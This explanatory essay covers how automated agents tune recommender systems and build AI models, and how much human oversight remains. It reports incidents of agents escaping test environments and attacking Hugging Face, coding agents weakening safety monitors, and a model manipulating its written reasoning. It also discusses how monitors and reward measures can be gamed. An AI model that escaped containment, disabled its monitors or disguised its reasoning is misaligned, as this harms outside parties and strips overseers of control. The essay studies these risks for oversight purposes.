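The most consequential decision to move from engineers to automated systems is what to test on viewers. At YouTube, viewers can receive recommendations from a model with a new reward before any engineer has reviewed that reward, whereas in NetEase's system an engineer selects each candidate before any user sees it.

The final review may also fail the fourth condition, because the engineers review the metrics that the online agent has been optimising. They could also ask, for example, whether the new reward favours videos that people later regret watching, but the review that Wang and colleagues describe does not require this.

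### Can anything replace the look?

Even if people no longer take that look, they may have more influence while making fewer decisions, because deciding whether a video site should pursue clicks or satisfaction affects viewers more than choosing between two learning rates. Wang and colleagues expect engineers to spend their time on strategic limits, ethical constraints and the long-term direction of the system. Meta reports that three engineers using its Ranking Engineer Agent produced proposals for eight models, work that would previously have needed sixteen engineers. At NetEase, engineers set the objectives, choose the metrics to protect and specify which code the agents may edit.

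Limits work as long as the people setting them can foresee what will go wrong. Nobody at Bing would have set an upper limit on queries per user, because the company wanted more queries. Someone had to see the poor search results to realise that the increase in queries was a bad sign.

Automatic records and tests can also reveal things that a tired engineer would miss. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) warns that manual search quickly becomes exhausting, is hard to reproduce and can lead people to exploit chance patterns in the validation data. Hasebrook and colleagues note that even when people record the settings they tried, their reasons for choosing them usually remain unclear. YouTube's offline agent must write an explanation with every proposal, and the journal keeps the results of both failed and successful experiments.

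Meta's A-MLE goes further by comparing each result with the current version of the model, breaking it down by type of user and advertisement, and repeating runs whose results vary too much. The breakdown can show that a model has improved on average but become worse for one group. The repeat runs reduced a common error in which the agent promoted a candidate after a single good result. Tests like these can add a criterion besides the main score, and they apply it consistently to every experiment. For known faults, they may well work better than the human inspection they replace.

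People still have to catch faults that nobody has written a test for. Automation makes this harder by increasing the number of experiments, producing changes whose effects are hard to predict, and encouraging people to trust the results.

### Five hours for a hundred experiments

Suppose an engineer has five hours a week to review experiments. That allows 30 minutes each for ten experiments, but only three minutes each for a hundred. In 30 minutes, the engineer can read the change, compare its results for different groups and look at some of the videos the model recommends. Three minutes is about enough to read a table of metrics, so the review again depends on the score. Spending 30 minutes on each of the hundred would take 50 hours, more than a normal working week.

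But the engineer doesn't have to review every experiment. If only five of the hundred are candidates for release, the engineer can spend an hour on each, twice as long as when there were ten to review. NetEase's process is similar. The 1,586 automatic evaluations cover two of the app's feeds, and the paper documents nine launch reviews for those feeds.

But the search has already selected the five candidates by their scores. Suppose one change in a hundred raises the score because of a fault, as the Bing bug did. Ten experiments have about a 10 percent chance of including at least one such change, and a hundred have about a 63 percent chance. Such a change is likely to end up among the five because the fault raises its score. The engineer has more time for each candidate but also more need to judge it by something other than its score. A review before release also comes too late to protect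 the viewers who took part in the live tests.

Extra time helps only if the engineer can understand the change. Toner and colleagues think close oversight of AI research is possible in principle, but they report that researchers already struggle to fully understand what current AI systems produce. So far, most changes in recommendation systems have been fairly ordinary. *AutoRSE* (2026), which tests agents on six recommendation tasks, finds that most of the agents' improvements are engineering refinements and that the agents rarely come up with higher-level ideas. Gao and colleagues found that their agent did best when it applied a technique that had worked on one model to a similar model.

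An engineer should have little trouble reviewing a change of that kind, or YouTube's switch between two standard update formulas. The new reward is harder to review. The engineer could read its formula in a minute, but would have to compare the actual recommendations to see which videos will gain or lose viewers.

### Automation bias

People may not make that effort if the system is usually right. Sterz and colleagues quote a definition of automation bias as the tendency to use an automated result "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias is more likely with a reliable system, because it makes sense for people to turn to other work when checking rarely finds anything. If nothing bad happens for some time, they can develop what psychologists call learned carelessness. An engineer who has approved 40 good proposals in a row has little reason to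 expect a problem in the next one.

Seeing the system's answer first can also affect what people notice. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant and then pays more attention to evidence that fits it. Having to justify decisions may make reviewers more attentive, but if they have to write a report only when they overrule the system, they may let a doubtful result through because they can't explain what is wrong with it. OpenAI's testers had similar trouble explaining their doubts and could say only that the model felt off. Reviewers who are also responsible for launching improvements have a further reason to approve them.

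Sterz and colleagues describe the evidence on whether human oversight works as mixed, with examples of operators who caught a system's errors. Training that exposes people to such errors can help them recognise later ones. Forming their own opinion before they see the system's may also help. In tuning, an engineer could compare the recommendations of the old and new models without knowing which model scored better.

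A-MLE shows how hard it is to tell from the outside whether a human checkpoint is working. Reviewers at Meta approved the agent's proposals without changes much more often than those from the earlier workflow. They pointed to sounder statistics, clearer reports of failed experiments and the breakdown of results by group. The high approval rate could mean that the proposals were better, or that reviewers checked them less carefully, as people tend to do with polished documents from a system with a good record. Meta could distinguish between these explanations by slipping in proposals with known faults and counting how many the reviewers reject, but Gao and colleagues do not report such a test.

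## What people still decide at AI companies

The agents at YouTube and NetEase improve recommendation models, which never take over the agents' work. OpenAI and Anthropic use agents to help build new language models, and later agents run on those models. A decision that people delegate to an agent can therefore shape the systems that make later decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures in 2026 on how much they delegate. The figures come mostly from the companies' own records, and AI models did much of the classification used to produce them.

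### Agent workdays at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", its name for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. Before June, the agents' total running time had been lower than the human staff's total working time.

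An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, the count includes the agents researchers start and the subagents those agents start, many of which run at the same time. If one agent starts five subagents and all six run for eight hours, they add six agent-workdays, even if the idea they work on fails.

OpenAI published a second report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, in November. By then the average had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

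OpenAI sorted the text the agents produced by type of work. It used a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January 2026 most of the agents' output was code. By August they were also giving researchers much more technical help and monitoring training runs far more. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output.

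That fraction would be small even if agents had a large say in planning, because a recommendation to drop a project takes one sentence, while the project's code may run to thousands of lines. Better evidence that people still do the planning is OpenAI's statement that people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

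### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI also used an AI agent to judge whether each delegated task had succeeded and to estimate how long a person would have needed for it. The September analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November estimates for tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

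| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These numbers may overstate how much the agents improved. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, and people who learn which tasks agents handle well will see more successes even with the same agents. The September report also counted tasks in which people stepped in, which they did at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group over the six months it covered.

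Between 1 August and 18 October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at an estimated 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of tasks writing the code that runs finished models for users. The monitoring figure doesn't show how many serious problems the agents missed, which matters more for oversight than how many routine ones they caught.

The researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about the main stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

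### Code and leadership at Anthropic

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its AI model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

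An engineer can lead a task while Claude writes all the code, so Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, tries to measure who leads the work. It reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude counts as leading when it completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. It did none of the measured work fully on its own.

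In *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the Chinese technology site IT之家 explains how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal chat and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. The resulting index gives more weight to tasks that take more human working time.

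The investigator and the rater were both versions of Claude, so they could share a tendency to overrate or underrate Claude's part in the work. Because the method was the same each time, the rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent is more informative than either figure alone, as long as newer versions of the rater apply the same standard as older ones.

### Experiments with a goal that people set

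Claude does best when someone else has already defined success. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again, much as the agent in autoresearch does. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

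The size of the speedup depends on how slow the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. But the test is the same for every model, so the comparison between models is sound. Claude also can't improve its result by changing the goal.

In a longer experiment, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, which is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The problem matters because people may have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers can imitate that situation by having a weak model teach a strong one. They then compare the strong model's score with the weak model's own score and with the score the strong model gets when it learns from correct answers.

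gap recovered = (score under weak supervision − weak model's own score) / (score with correct answers − weak model's own score)

In roughly a week, two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap between the weak model's score and the score the strong model would reach with correct answers. The agents recovered 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. If those two scores were 60 and 80 percent, the humans' result would bring the strong model to 64.6 percent and the agents' result would bring it to 79.4. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

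The two sides had unequal resources, since two people working normal hours together put in about 80 hours in a week. The agents' result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in its products. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and a score showed the agents how close each attempt came to the best possible result, so most of the problem was already a search when the agents started.

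### Can AI take over the judging?

If people only choose the problems and judge the results, it matters whether AI can learn to do those things too. Anthropic looked for evidence in its researchers' working sessions from January to March 2026 on open-ended questions, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, gave Claude models the session up to that point, and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the AI's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 percent of these comparisons, and the newer Mythos Preview won 64 percent.

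The comparison favours the AI because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the person had made a poor choice. The company did the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. There, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Suppose that a researcher's decisions were all of one kind or the other and that Mythos Preview matched both figures. If a share p of the decisions were poor ones, the AI would do better in this proportion of cases:

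0.64 × p + 0.20 × (1 − p)

This exceeds one half only if p is above 0.68, so the AI would be the better guide overall only for a researcher who went wrong more than two thirds of the time. Because every model was tested on the same 129 moments, the rise from 51 to 64 percent still suggests that newer models are better at spotting a way forward when a person is stuck. That ability is useful in an assistant that doesn't have the final say.

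Choosing between whole research projects appears to be harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

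With 92 pairs, random guessing would often score about five percentage points above or below 50 percent, so these results can't rank the models precisely. The original 60 percent is only about two such margins above chance. But the rerun gives no sign that this kind of judgement improves as models get better at carrying out research.

However, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. Benchmark results show which predictions were right, and a model can learn from many such results. The value of a safety proposal, by contrast, is a matter of expert opinion, and the 77 percent estimate suggests that people often disagree about it. AI may therefore take over choosing the next experiment well before it can decide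 which problems deserve attention.

Anthropic doubts that leaving this last choice to people would hold back automation much. It argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. It also points out that AI systems have acquired other abilities that once seemed out of reach, such as explaining why a joke is funny. TASTE shows that AI systems had not acquired the ability to choose safety projects by late 2026, but it doesn't rule out that they will later.

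### Too much to review

As Claude writes more code, people have more to check, and Anthropic reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they join the codebase. When the company ran this reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. The engineers who wrote that code had missed them.

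Staff can also lose track of work they nominally direct. One Anthropic employee described good days when everything seems automated, and others when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". On the bad days, that employee still had the authority to stop the work but did not understand it well enough to be an effective checkpoint.

Most of the monitoring at Anthropic is automatic too. One system checks agents' actions before they happen and blocks dangerous ones. In August 2026, it blocked about 0.002 percent of more than a billion agent decisions, or over 20,000. A second system looks at finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. The roughly 50 of these with the highest priority go to people, IT之家 reports.

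People therefore read about one flagged transcript in 2,000. That may be a sensible use of their time if the automatic ranking is good. But if the ranking consistently gives some kind of harmful behaviour a low priority, reviewers will never see an example of it and will have no reason to correct the ranking. They could check for this by reading a random sample of the remaining transcripts.

Agents can also interfere with monitoring. According to EconoTimes, an OpenAI incident report from 20 October 2026 described two internal coding agents that had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Unlike the agent in autoresearch, which couldn't edit its scoring file, a coding agent with access to a company's wider codebase may be able to edit the software that monitors it, unless engineers block its access to that software.

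Companies also look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the company's ability to rely on this method is "progressively diminishing" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). GPT-6 Astra can manipulate its written reasoning, and some models can complete complex tasks without writing any.

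### When OpenAI stopped the loop

OpenAI's staff interrupted the process in the summer of 2026, after a swarm of the company's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service, which supplies the isolated computing environments needed for training. It later restored the service with much stricter limits.

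The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them with attacks and extend its monitoring. Other research continued, some of it under tighter controls. Some experiments on Astra-class models also continued, but between 20 July and 6 August most of the computing they used went to runs meant to test the new safety and security measures.

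On 7 August, early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the highest risk level in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI then required researchers to run the model in more secure environments. In the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent over the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the fall.

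With Astra's allocation before the new restrictions set at 100, those percentages imply the following amounts:

| Models | Before 7 August | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra class | 100 | 41 |
| All others | 293 | 343 |
| Total | 393 | 384 |

The total fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI says that researchers moved computing from the restricted work to other uses. The August restrictions concerned the dangers of one class of model, and work on that class fell sharply, so the small drop in the total doesn't mean that they failed. But the experiments on other models may produce methods that researchers later apply to Astra's successors. As OpenAI notes, anyone who wants a pause to slow the whole research process also has to decide what happens to the computing it frees.

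The pause shows that people at OpenAI had the authority to stop training and used it over a concern unrelated to the model's score. But they acted after the agents had caused an incident at another company. A checkpoint before the agents received that much freedom would have required someone to foresee the escape.

Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry agrees on shared safety standards. Pachocki also writes that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to build defences. Kahn calls these two positions somewhat contradictory. A company that accepts both has to decide case by case which to follow, and competitors affect that decision. Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

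### Approval before a successor starts work

People can approve a new model at three points: before the company trains it, before staff and agents use it internally, and before the public gets it. For recursive improvement, the second approval matters most, because agents then start running on the new model and working on its successor. If people review a model thoroughly only before public release, it may already have been helping to build the next one for weeks or months.

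Large AI companies have written safety frameworks that set out what they will do when a model reaches certain levels of ability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one, "High", if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The upper one, "Critical", is fully automated AI research. It could show up as an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or as a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At that level, the framework commits OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

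Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold at two years' worth of progress in one year, based on the average pace from 2018 to 2024. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the model evaluation group METR, estimates that Anthropic's results on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate. The estimate gives an idea of how close such a threshold may be, but the policy measures progress differently, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

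If a company with a threshold based on the speed of progress has to see several months of fast progress before it can be sure, the new models will have been speeding up research for all of that time. Tests of what an agent can do could give an earlier warning, but the company would need to know which results predict faster research. The company that wants to continue also chooses and interprets the tests. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. One limit of such arrangements is that outside readers may be unable to check the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its assessment.

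### Indicators of oversight

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures for tracking automated AI research. They define oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. Their main concern is the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much people achieve.

Automation can narrow or widen the gap in oversight. Agents leave extensive logs, and companies can monitor agents continuously, which human employees would not accept. Agents also free researchers' time for checking. But they produce more work to check, and people who no longer write the code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to find its errors. If a company employs far fewer researchers, fewer people will be in a position to object. The gap can also widen even if a company remains able to check the work carefully, because it may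 decide not to pay for more careful checking.

These are the measures that Chan and colleagues recommend to companies for tracking oversight:

| Indicator | What a company would record | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| AI in high-stakes decisions | Where AI systems make or influence important research decisions | Lower |
| Researchers' time | How much time people spend on each kind of work, including checking | Lower |
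| Permission lists | What AI systems may do without asking | Lower |
| Subversion incidents | Cases in which AI systems undermine the company's controls | Medium |
| Retrospectives | How well past oversight worked, including the errors it missed | Highest |

No single number is enough to judge whether a company's use of AI in high-stakes decisions is a problem. More use could be harmless if the AI's work is reliable, but Chan and colleagues would be seriously concerned if the company also found more defects in that work. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for measures that companies won't publish, perhaps combining the figures for the whole industry.

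Many of the headline numbers from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as agent running time and AI's share of code, measure how much work AI does. They provide little information about how much faulty work the people in charge miss. Anthropic's study of past bugs on claude.ai is closer to the retrospective in the last row of the table, but it tested the automated reviewer and covered only faults that had already led to incidents.

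### Where to draw the line

People still have to decide when an indicator calls for action. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, started a project on recursive self-improvement with a grant of $875,000 because there are no agreed signals for when such self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring. According to the institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, experts broadly agree that self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight but have not settled what it should be. Krystal Jackson, the project's research director, asks in its first essay, *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which arrangements of people and AI systems call for stronger safeguards.

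A commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), proposes five levels:

| Level | What the AI does | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives ordinary help with research | No extra limits |
| 2 | Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolation from other systems, and logs |
| 3 | Proposes hypotheses and changes its own structure | Limited resources and compulsory outside tests |
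| 4 | Does most of the research and development | A special licence and continuous audits |
| 5 | Improves itself fully | No unsupervised development |

Autoresearch would be at level 2, and the agents in Hyperagents, which rewrite their own code, would be at level 3. Anthropic's figure of 26 percent is short of "most", but it rose by about 25 points in six months, so a company could move from level 3 to level 4 faster than a regulator could set up a licence.

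The commentary adds four gates. One limits what a system may change about itself, and another limits its access to important resources. The evaluation gate separates proposing, making and judging a change, so that one system can't control all three. The last gate requires people to approve every major change before the company uses it. This would keep a human decision between one generation and the next, but review is already a bottleneck, and the proposal doesn't solve that. If reviewers didn't understand a change, they could refuse it and slow progress, or approve it and weaken the gate.

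### Which duties are binding

Companies adopted their safety frameworks voluntarily, but Pachocki wants them to be mandatory and enforced by outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies. California law already requires part of this. Since January 2026, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it.

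The act requires a company's framework to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or use it extensively internally. The framework must also explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state, normally every three months.

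Once a company publishes a threshold for automated research, California can hold it to the response it promised. But the company chooses the threshold, and it can change its framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The California act doesn't require a person to approve the training of a successor model.

New York (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*) and Illinois (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*) have also passed laws. The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments, and Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to deadlines for carrying them out.

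| Measure | Main duties | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Follow a published framework, assess internal use, report serious incidents within 15 days | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits | In force from the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | No |
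| Indicators from Chan and colleagues | Track and report automation and oversight | No |
| Huxiu's levels and gates | Licences, audits and human approval | No |

The European Union's AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models apply to models that a company places on the EU market. The Act's preamble excludes a company's own model if it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model built only to do research inside the company might therefore be exempt, even if it helped to design models that the company later sold.

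Courts may impose duties that lawmakers have not. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from test environments, and asked the court to order safeguards. If the court does so, OpenAI will be legally required to follow safeguards for containing agents during testing, before their release.

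## How a tuning loop can drift without wanting anything

The escapes in California's lawsuit against OpenAI were obvious failures. A tuning loop can also drift from its purpose in small steps that each look like an improvement. This can happen simply because the loop keeps whatever scores highest on an imperfect measure and builds the next version from it, even if nothing in the loop prefers the wrong result.

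### Why the top score is partly error

A score mixes what people care about with something else:

score = true value + error

A candidate's score is its true value plus some error. The error may come from chance, such as an easy batch of test questions, or from a lasting fault in the measure, such as a judge that overrates long answers. The tuner has only the total score, so when it picks the highest-scoring candidate, it tends to pick one with both a high true value and an error that inflates its score.

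Suppose that true values and errors both follow bell curves, have nothing to do with each other, and that the errors average zero. How much better a candidate really is than the average candidate can then be estimated from its score:

expected true advantage = score advantage × variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

If the candidates' true values and the errors in their scores have equal variance, half of the winner's apparent advantage is real on average. When the average candidate scores 60 and the winner scores 68, the winner is probably about 4 points better than average, and the other 4 points are error. Variance is the square of the spread, so if the true values are only half as spread out as the errors, they have a quarter of the variance, and only a fifth of the advantage is real on average.

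More trials make the overstatement larger. In this table, errors have a spread of 1:

| Candidates tried | Winner's average error if all are equally good | Winner's average error if true values also have a spread of 1 | Winner's true advantage in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The longer a search runs, the more its best scores overstate how good the candidates are. The search also finds better candidates, unless they are all equally good, in which case the higher scores come only from luck.

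Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern phrased it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The formula shows one way this happens. As real improvements become harder to find, the true values of new candidates vary less, and error makes up a growing share of each measured gain.

The problem is worse when the changes that inflate the score also do harm, as misleading video titles do when they attract clicks and annoy viewers. Suppose that true values have a standard deviation of 0.5, errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is −0.8. The expected change in true value for each extra point of score is then (0.25 − 0.4) / 0.45, or about −0.33, so selecting for higher scores makes the result worse on average.

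### Fresh error and inherited error

A single variant that wins by luck does limited harm if the luck disappears at the next test. A loop might make ten variants of the current version each round and keep the highest-scoring one. Each variant changes the true value by a random amount with a spread of 1, and the scoring errors have the same spread.

If the errors come from luck in the test, every round draws them afresh. But if they come from a trait of the system, such as long answers that the judge overrates, the next version starts with that trait and selection adds to it. The averages are:

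| Rounds | True improvement | Overstatement with fresh error | Overstatement with inherited error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 1.1 | 10.9 |
| 50 | 54 | 1.1 | 54 |

A new set of test questions exposes the fresh error, but it doesn't expose the inherited error if the same judge marks the answers. A loop like AIDE² can introduce fresh error by accepting a rewrite that scored well by luck. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* gives an example of inherited error, in which answers kept getting longer until the researchers added a rule about length.

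The true value still rises in this table because the traits that fool the judge do no harm. If they did as much harm as in the misleading-titles example, the true value would fall in every round.

An evaluator can also inherit errors. In a forum post on AI systems that improve other AI systems, Quintin Pope imagines a model that cleans its successor's training text by removing passages it finds factually implausible. The model is slightly biased against some group of people, so it removes too many favourable passages about the group and too few hostile ones. The next model learns a stronger bias from the remaining text, then cleans the text for the model after it.

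A simple equation describes such a chain:

next error = carry-over × present error + new error

With a carry-over of 0, each generation's error is entirely new. With a carry-over of 0.8, an error of 10 shrinks to about 1 after ten generations. With a carry-over of 1, it stays at 10 while new errors add to it, and with 1.2 it grows to about 62. Pope's example shows how the carry-over could exceed 1 but doesn't include a figure, which would depend on the model and on how much text it removes.

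Pope thinks that automated changes to training data carry more risk of drift than changes to the training method, because a new architecture or optimiser is unlikely to favour particular opinions. If that is right, a loop that tunes only learning rates has little influence on a model's opinions, and one that writes rewards or selects data has much more.

Recommendation systems already learn from data that they helped to create. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) describes how an item that is popular early gets recommended more, which gives the system more data about it and leads to still more recommendations. Newer items may be just as good but never get recommended enough to produce the data that would show it.

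### Short-sighted learners with an outer loop

A designer can try to prevent such effects by building a learner that gains nothing from them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that an outer loop can undo this precaution without any change to the loss or the reward.

"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" begins with a news site whose recommender is judged by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can become more accurate by making better predictions, or by changing the site's users so that they are easier to predict, for instance by driving away readers with unusual tastes. The paper's term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs is auto-induced distributional shift.

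A myopic learner adjusts itself using only the result of the current step. It gets no credit for making later steps easier, so it should ignore opportunities to do so. Krueger and colleagues say the incentive to take those opportunities is present but hidden from the learner.

They then added population-based training, which copies the weights of the best learners over those of the worst. In their version, the top fifth replaced the bottom fifth after a fixed number of steps. On two small test problems, the outer loop tuned the learning rate and scored each learner by its result on the last step before the comparison.

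In the prediction test, a learner guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so the most accurate guess on average is zero for each. But if its guess for one of them is above 0.5, the other will not vary on the next step. Guessing just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error now but makes the next step easier to predict. A learner fails the test if it guesses above 0.5.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move:

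| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more on the present step but reduces the reward on the next step by 1. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. The designers asked for a learner that maximises only its present reward, so defecting is the correct behaviour. Cooperating counts as failure because the learner gives up present reward to improve its own future situation.

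The ordinary short-sighted learners passed both tests without the outer loop but often failed with it, especially when the population was large and the loop made changes often. A large population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to give up immediate reward, and frequent copying lets that learner's behaviour spread.

One of the two mechanisms Krueger and colleagues found is that the outer loop measures results over a longer period than the learner does. When they replaced population-based training with another outer loop, learners still failed if that loop added up the rewards from several steps, but passed if it counted only one step.

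Population-based training caused failures even when it compared the learners after every step, so the longer period can't explain those failures. The other mechanism is a correlation: a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so its reward tends to be higher. Suppose five learners all cooperate and one switches to defecting. It earns 0.5 once, and the outer loop copies it over another learner. On the next step, the original defector earns −0.5 because it defected on the previous step, which is the lowest reward of the five. The outer loop copies the newer defector over it, and defection fails to spread through the group.

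This correlation can mislead even a learner that has no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each move, and set it to count only the present reward. In 10 of 30 runs, it learned to cooperate most of the time. They had to arrange the starting conditions to get this result, since otherwise it always learned to defect.

#### The simulated news site

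The news simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article at the top of the page makes users more interested in its type, and users who like the top article come back more often. The recommender is a small neural network that predicts which article each user will click. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, with and without an outer loop that copied the most accurate recommenders every ten steps. The outer loop copied only weights in this experiment and did not tune any settings.

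The outer loop made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically dominated the site. Greater accuracy does not fully explain the extra change, because recommenders with the outer loop changed their users more than equally accurate ones without it when accuracy was above 60 percent, and less when it was below.

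The simulation was bound to produce some drift, since recommendations alter users' interests in it. The outer loop increased that drift when the mix of users started out roughly even and changed faster than individual interests did. The paper calls the simulation an extremely crude picture of reality, so we can't use it to estimate how large the effect would be on a real site.

#### Moving learners between environments

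The proposed remedy, context swapping, puts each learner in its own copy of the environment and rotates the learners among the copies at every step. If one learner gives up reward to improve its environment, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit, so the first gains no advantage in the outer loop.

Context swapping reduced failures in the two test problems to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. But when there were only ten learners and they were compared after every step, they still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. Swapping failed on the simulated news site because the copies of the site had developed different users, so the best recommendations in one were no longer the best in another. It did not noticeably reduce the drift that the outer loop caused, and it made recommenders without an outer loop learn less well. A company with one connected community of users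 would also struggle to create separate copies.

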